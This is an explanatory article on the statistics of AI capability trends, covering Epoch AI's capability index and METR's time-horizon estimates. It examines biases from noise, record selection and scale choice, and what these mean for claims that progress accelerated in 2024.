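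The fit also gives less influence to scores near 0% and 100%. When benchmarks have equal slopes, an error in a score's log-odds counts in proportion to [p(1 − p)]², so a score of 99% has about 1/640 of the influence of a score of 50%. Binomial noise alone would justify a ratio of about 1/25. The fit therefore loses some information from nearly saturated tests, but a perfect score on one of them does not distort the fit.

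Sampling noise is a small part of the index's error. In cross-validation, the mean squared error of the predicted scores was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Sampling 100 questions gives a standard error of at most 5 points, which would account for about a quarter of the mean squared error. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in test settings and from models' particular strengths. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

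An error that changes over time is more worrying. The researchers think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat part of the sigmoid. The first model to do well on such a benchmark could look more capable than it is until other strong models have been tested on it.

Among models that set a new record at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Dropping random sets of benchmarks gave slopes between 0.43 and 0.64. The researchers also fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimated at April 2024. The slope was 0.35 before the breakpoint and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as steep.

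They tested this procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. The acceleration in the real data fell just short of the factor of two they required for a detection, so the breakpoint is weak evidence by itself.

### Four metrics and eight curves

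Epoch AI ran a broader test in April 2026, using data from 2023 onward for its main comparison.

| Metric | Construction | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Joint sigmoid fit to benchmark scores | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Logarithm of the length of task that a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Ability estimated from answers to individual questions | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Ability estimated from guess-corrected accuracy on machine-learning tasks | No |

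The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric by unweighted least squares. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The six in between were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. They fitted each curve to the earlier models, measured its error in predicting the next six months, and repeated this as the earlier set grew.

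For the three metrics that accelerated, two lines described the trend best overall: one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't determine its shape. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best.

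The three positive results are not independent. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also in the ECI. If contamination raised recent scores on these benchmarks, both indices would rise too fast. All three metrics also lean toward programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

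Epoch AI corrected WeirdML accuracies for guessing and for each task's ceiling, then clipped negative results to zero. Unlike the earlier log-odds examples, this fit uses the scores directly, so zeros don't produce infinite values. But clipping raises scores that fall below zero by chance and leaves scores that are too high by chance unchanged, so it biases low scores upward on average. For example, on a task with 100 test items, a guessing rate of 25% and no ceiling below 100%, a model with a true corrected accuracy of 1% averages 2.9% after clipping, and one with 10% averages 10.1%.

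Clipping makes the weakest models look too good and barely affects the others. The weakest models are mostly old, so clipping flattens the early part of the trend and tends to create an apparent acceleration. It therefore probably doesn't explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that the benchmark's restrictions, including a limit of five attempts and no external tools, differ from what developers have recently trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a modest break in the trend.

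### Lucky records

By default, Epoch AI uses only models that set a new record score, and this running maximum favours scores inflated by luck. If two equally capable models have independent, normally distributed errors, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high.

If luck raises every record score by the same amount, the fitted line is too high but its slope is right. The slope becomes too steep when luck grows over time, for example because developers release more models. The first model also counts as a record whatever its error, so selection inflates only later scores. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 capability units, and the record is the best of two similar models at the start of a two-year period and the best of ten at the end. Luck then raises the last record by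 about 0.1 units more than the first. At 0.55 units a year, the true gain is 1.1 units, so the measured trend is about 9% too steep. This effect is too small to explain a near-doubling of the slope.

Epoch AI says that its high-level conclusions held with three other ways of preparing the data:

- **Named releases** includes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
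- **Daily maximum** repeats the current record for every day until another model beats it.
- **Daily interpolated** draws straight lines between successive records, so that frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

Both daily versions start from the same records, so they contain the same lucky errors. The daily maximum can give those errors more weight, because when the trend rises 0.55 units a year, a record that is 0.1 units too high stands for about two months longer than it should. Named releases are the useful check, because the choice of models does not depend on the errors in Epoch AI's scores.

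### METR's two regressions

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, timed with skilled people, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The calculation has two stages, and a note by METR (2026) explains the first. For each model, METR fits

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

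to the results of about 230 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each. Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses a likelihood fit to the successes and failures, so it never takes the log-odds of a noisy score. The second stage is an ordinary least-squares regression of log h on release date. Dividing log 2 by its slope gives the doubling time.

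The task suite limits how well METR can measure the best models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the time horizons of frontier models in 2025 were between one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. METR (2026) later doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, to 31. This cut the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

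Until March 2026, the first stage also mistakenly included a penalty on β² that made every fitted curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% near or beyond the longest tasks. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which inflated the horizons of strong models. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

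A 20% cut is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 doublings. Its effect on the trend depends on how the error was spread over time. The table assumes many models evenly spaced over two years and an original doubling time of four months, so horizons doubled six times.

| Error in the original horizons | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|
| Rises steadily from zero to 0.32 doublings | 4.2 months |
| Zero in the first year, 0.32 doublings too high in the second | 4.4 months |
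| 0.32 doublings too low in the first year, 0.32 too high in the second | 4.8 months |

The last row is an upper bound because METR found smaller effects on the earlier models. The correction matters more over short periods. If the error rose steadily to 0.32 doublings within one year, correcting for it would change a doubling time of 4.0 months to 4.5.

Other reasonable choices of curve matter as much. METR found that they lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. This happens because strong models sometimes fail very short tasks. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures unless its slope is shallow, so a few of them flatten the fit. To demonstrate this, METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better.

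### Noise in human task times

Attenuation affects METR's trend through the first stage, where the horizontal axis is the human time for each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times.

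Tasks that appear unusually long tend to be overestimates. If log lengths and their errors are normal and the errors are equally large for all tasks, a task's true log length is on average only λ times as far from the suite's mean, μ, as its measured one. Success therefore falls more slowly with measured length, and the curve reaches 50% farther from the mean:

log of fitted horizon ≈ μ + (log h − μ)/λ

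Because noise flattens the first regression, the estimated horizons are too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. This steepens the second regression, the trend in log horizons, by a factor of 1/λ. With a λ of 0.9, a true doubling time of 4.4 months would appear as 4.0 months.

In the real suite, the errors are largest for long tasks, so they mostly affect the newest models. If true task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 30 hours, and researchers estimate them all with METR's typical error, λ is only about 0.47.

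METR tried to remove this bias by simulation-extrapolation, assuming that the log horizon changes linearly with the variance of the noise added to the task lengths. The formula above supports this assumption, because 1/λ is one plus the ratio of noise variance to true variance. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain had effects ranging from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase.

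An error in one model's estimated horizon has a limited effect on a long trend. If the 36% cut is right, Opus 4.6's uncorrected horizon was about 56% too high, or 0.64 doublings. If the last of ten models, evenly spaced over two years with a four-month doubling time, has an error of this size, the slope is about 5% too steep. With five models over one year, the same error makes the slope 17% too steep. Evidence of a recent acceleration is therefore much more sensitive to a single error than the long-run doubling time is.

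The 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If noise lowers β to 0.8, it is less than a fifth. For most models, the lowered β makes the published 80% horizon too short. METR's correction raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by only 9%, because its inflated 50% horizon had offset part of the effect.

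*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues the opposite, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Its Bayesian model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It distinguishes a "typical" horizon, for tasks of average difficulty for their length, from a "marginal" one, for a random task of that length. Hard tasks lower the marginal horizon more than easy ones raise it.

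METR's Thomas Kwa replied that its curve passes through the results for all tasks of a given length, so it is already closer to the marginal definition. The reanalysis's author accepted that it was wrong to call METR's method "typical". For one recent model, the reanalysis estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, suggested that the reanalysis had treated errors in researchers' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. His Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore looks weak, though the disagreement shows that an 80% horizon depends heavily on the assumed source of the scatter.

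### Which trajectory?

The same reanalysis makes a stronger case about the trend. It fitted four paths of ability over time to METR's newer data, and all four matched past results about equally well.

| Path of log horizon | Average date for a one-month 50% horizon | Average date for a 125-year 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
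| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. All the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human task times as exact. The straight-line fit is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that time horizons accelerated, because the newer data start at about the time of the bend in 2024 and contain little of the slower trend before it. Adding the older models made the bend visible, and a single smooth curve did not fit it well. The data can therefore support a speed-up in 2024 while leaving open whether growth has sped up again since.

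More recent estimates depend heavily on which models analysts include. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that progress on the company's benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it added unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change in speed.

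Adding unreleased models can mix two kinds of date. Suppose developers release models three months after finishing them. If analysts date public models by release but the latest internal ones by completion, 15 months of progress can appear to take 12, making progress look 1.25 times as fast as it was. METR put the overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. It warned that the index, which covers tasks with easily checked answers, may overstate real improvement, and that growth in the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow.

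For time horizons, more data points will not help much without longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

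### Does the vertical axis have a unit?

The choice of scale can also bend a trend. Critics of capability scales accept that an index can rank models, but argue that no transform gives the distances between them a natural unit. On the ECI's logistic curve, going from 50% to 90% is a slightly smaller step than going from 90% to 99%. The ECI's developers also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the first step is more than four times as large as the second. Both fitted the scores about equally well, so the data provide no clear basis for choosing between them.

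The index's builders defend the shared sigmoid as the simplest model that works. The index's rankings broadly match the experience of people who use the models, and its capability estimates accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). The builders concede that the meaning of a capability score of 3 is unclear. Predictive success shows that the index captures something real about the models, but a stretched version of the index could predict just as well if analysts adjusted the prediction formula to match.

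Measuring time horizons in minutes, a real unit, does not necessarily avoid the problem, because equal ratios of human time need not be equal steps for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with log time. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate after leaving this flat range, progress measured by difficulty has accelerated.

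Some accelerations remain after a change of scale. Suppose capability follows one line up to a certain date and a line twice as steep after it. Any smooth stretching of the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after that date by the same factor, so their ratio is still two. Over longer periods, the two lines cover different parts of the scale, so stretching can change the ratio of their average slopes.

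Noise makes it hard to compare slopes close to the break. Suppose the slopes are the ECI's 0.35 and 0.69, and models scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 0.1 units. With five evenly spaced models in the half-year on each side, the difference between the slopes is 0.34, with a standard error of 0.36. With 15 models over 18 months on each side, the standard error falls to 0.08, but the comparison relies on distances between much weaker and much stronger models.

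A break in the trend can also be an artefact if the relation between score and capability changes at the level models had reached in 2024. Critics suspect this of both the ECI, which gained many reasoning-heavy benchmarks around then, and METR's suite, which combines collections of short and long tasks. If the newer tests separate strong models more sharply than the joint fit allows for, steady progress would seem to speed up once models reached them. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no acceleration, which is consistent with this account but also with Epoch AI's explanation.

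| Claim | Dependence on the scale | Dependence on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Newer frontier models outrank those of 2023 | None, if only the order matters | Small, because the gaps are large |
| Progress sped up abruptly in 2024 | Only if the scale bends at the same point | Large close to the break |
| Average progress since 2024 has been twice as fast | Large | Small over long periods |
| Time horizons have sped up again since 2024 | Large, because it assumes that log time is the right scale | Large, because the newest horizons are the least certain |
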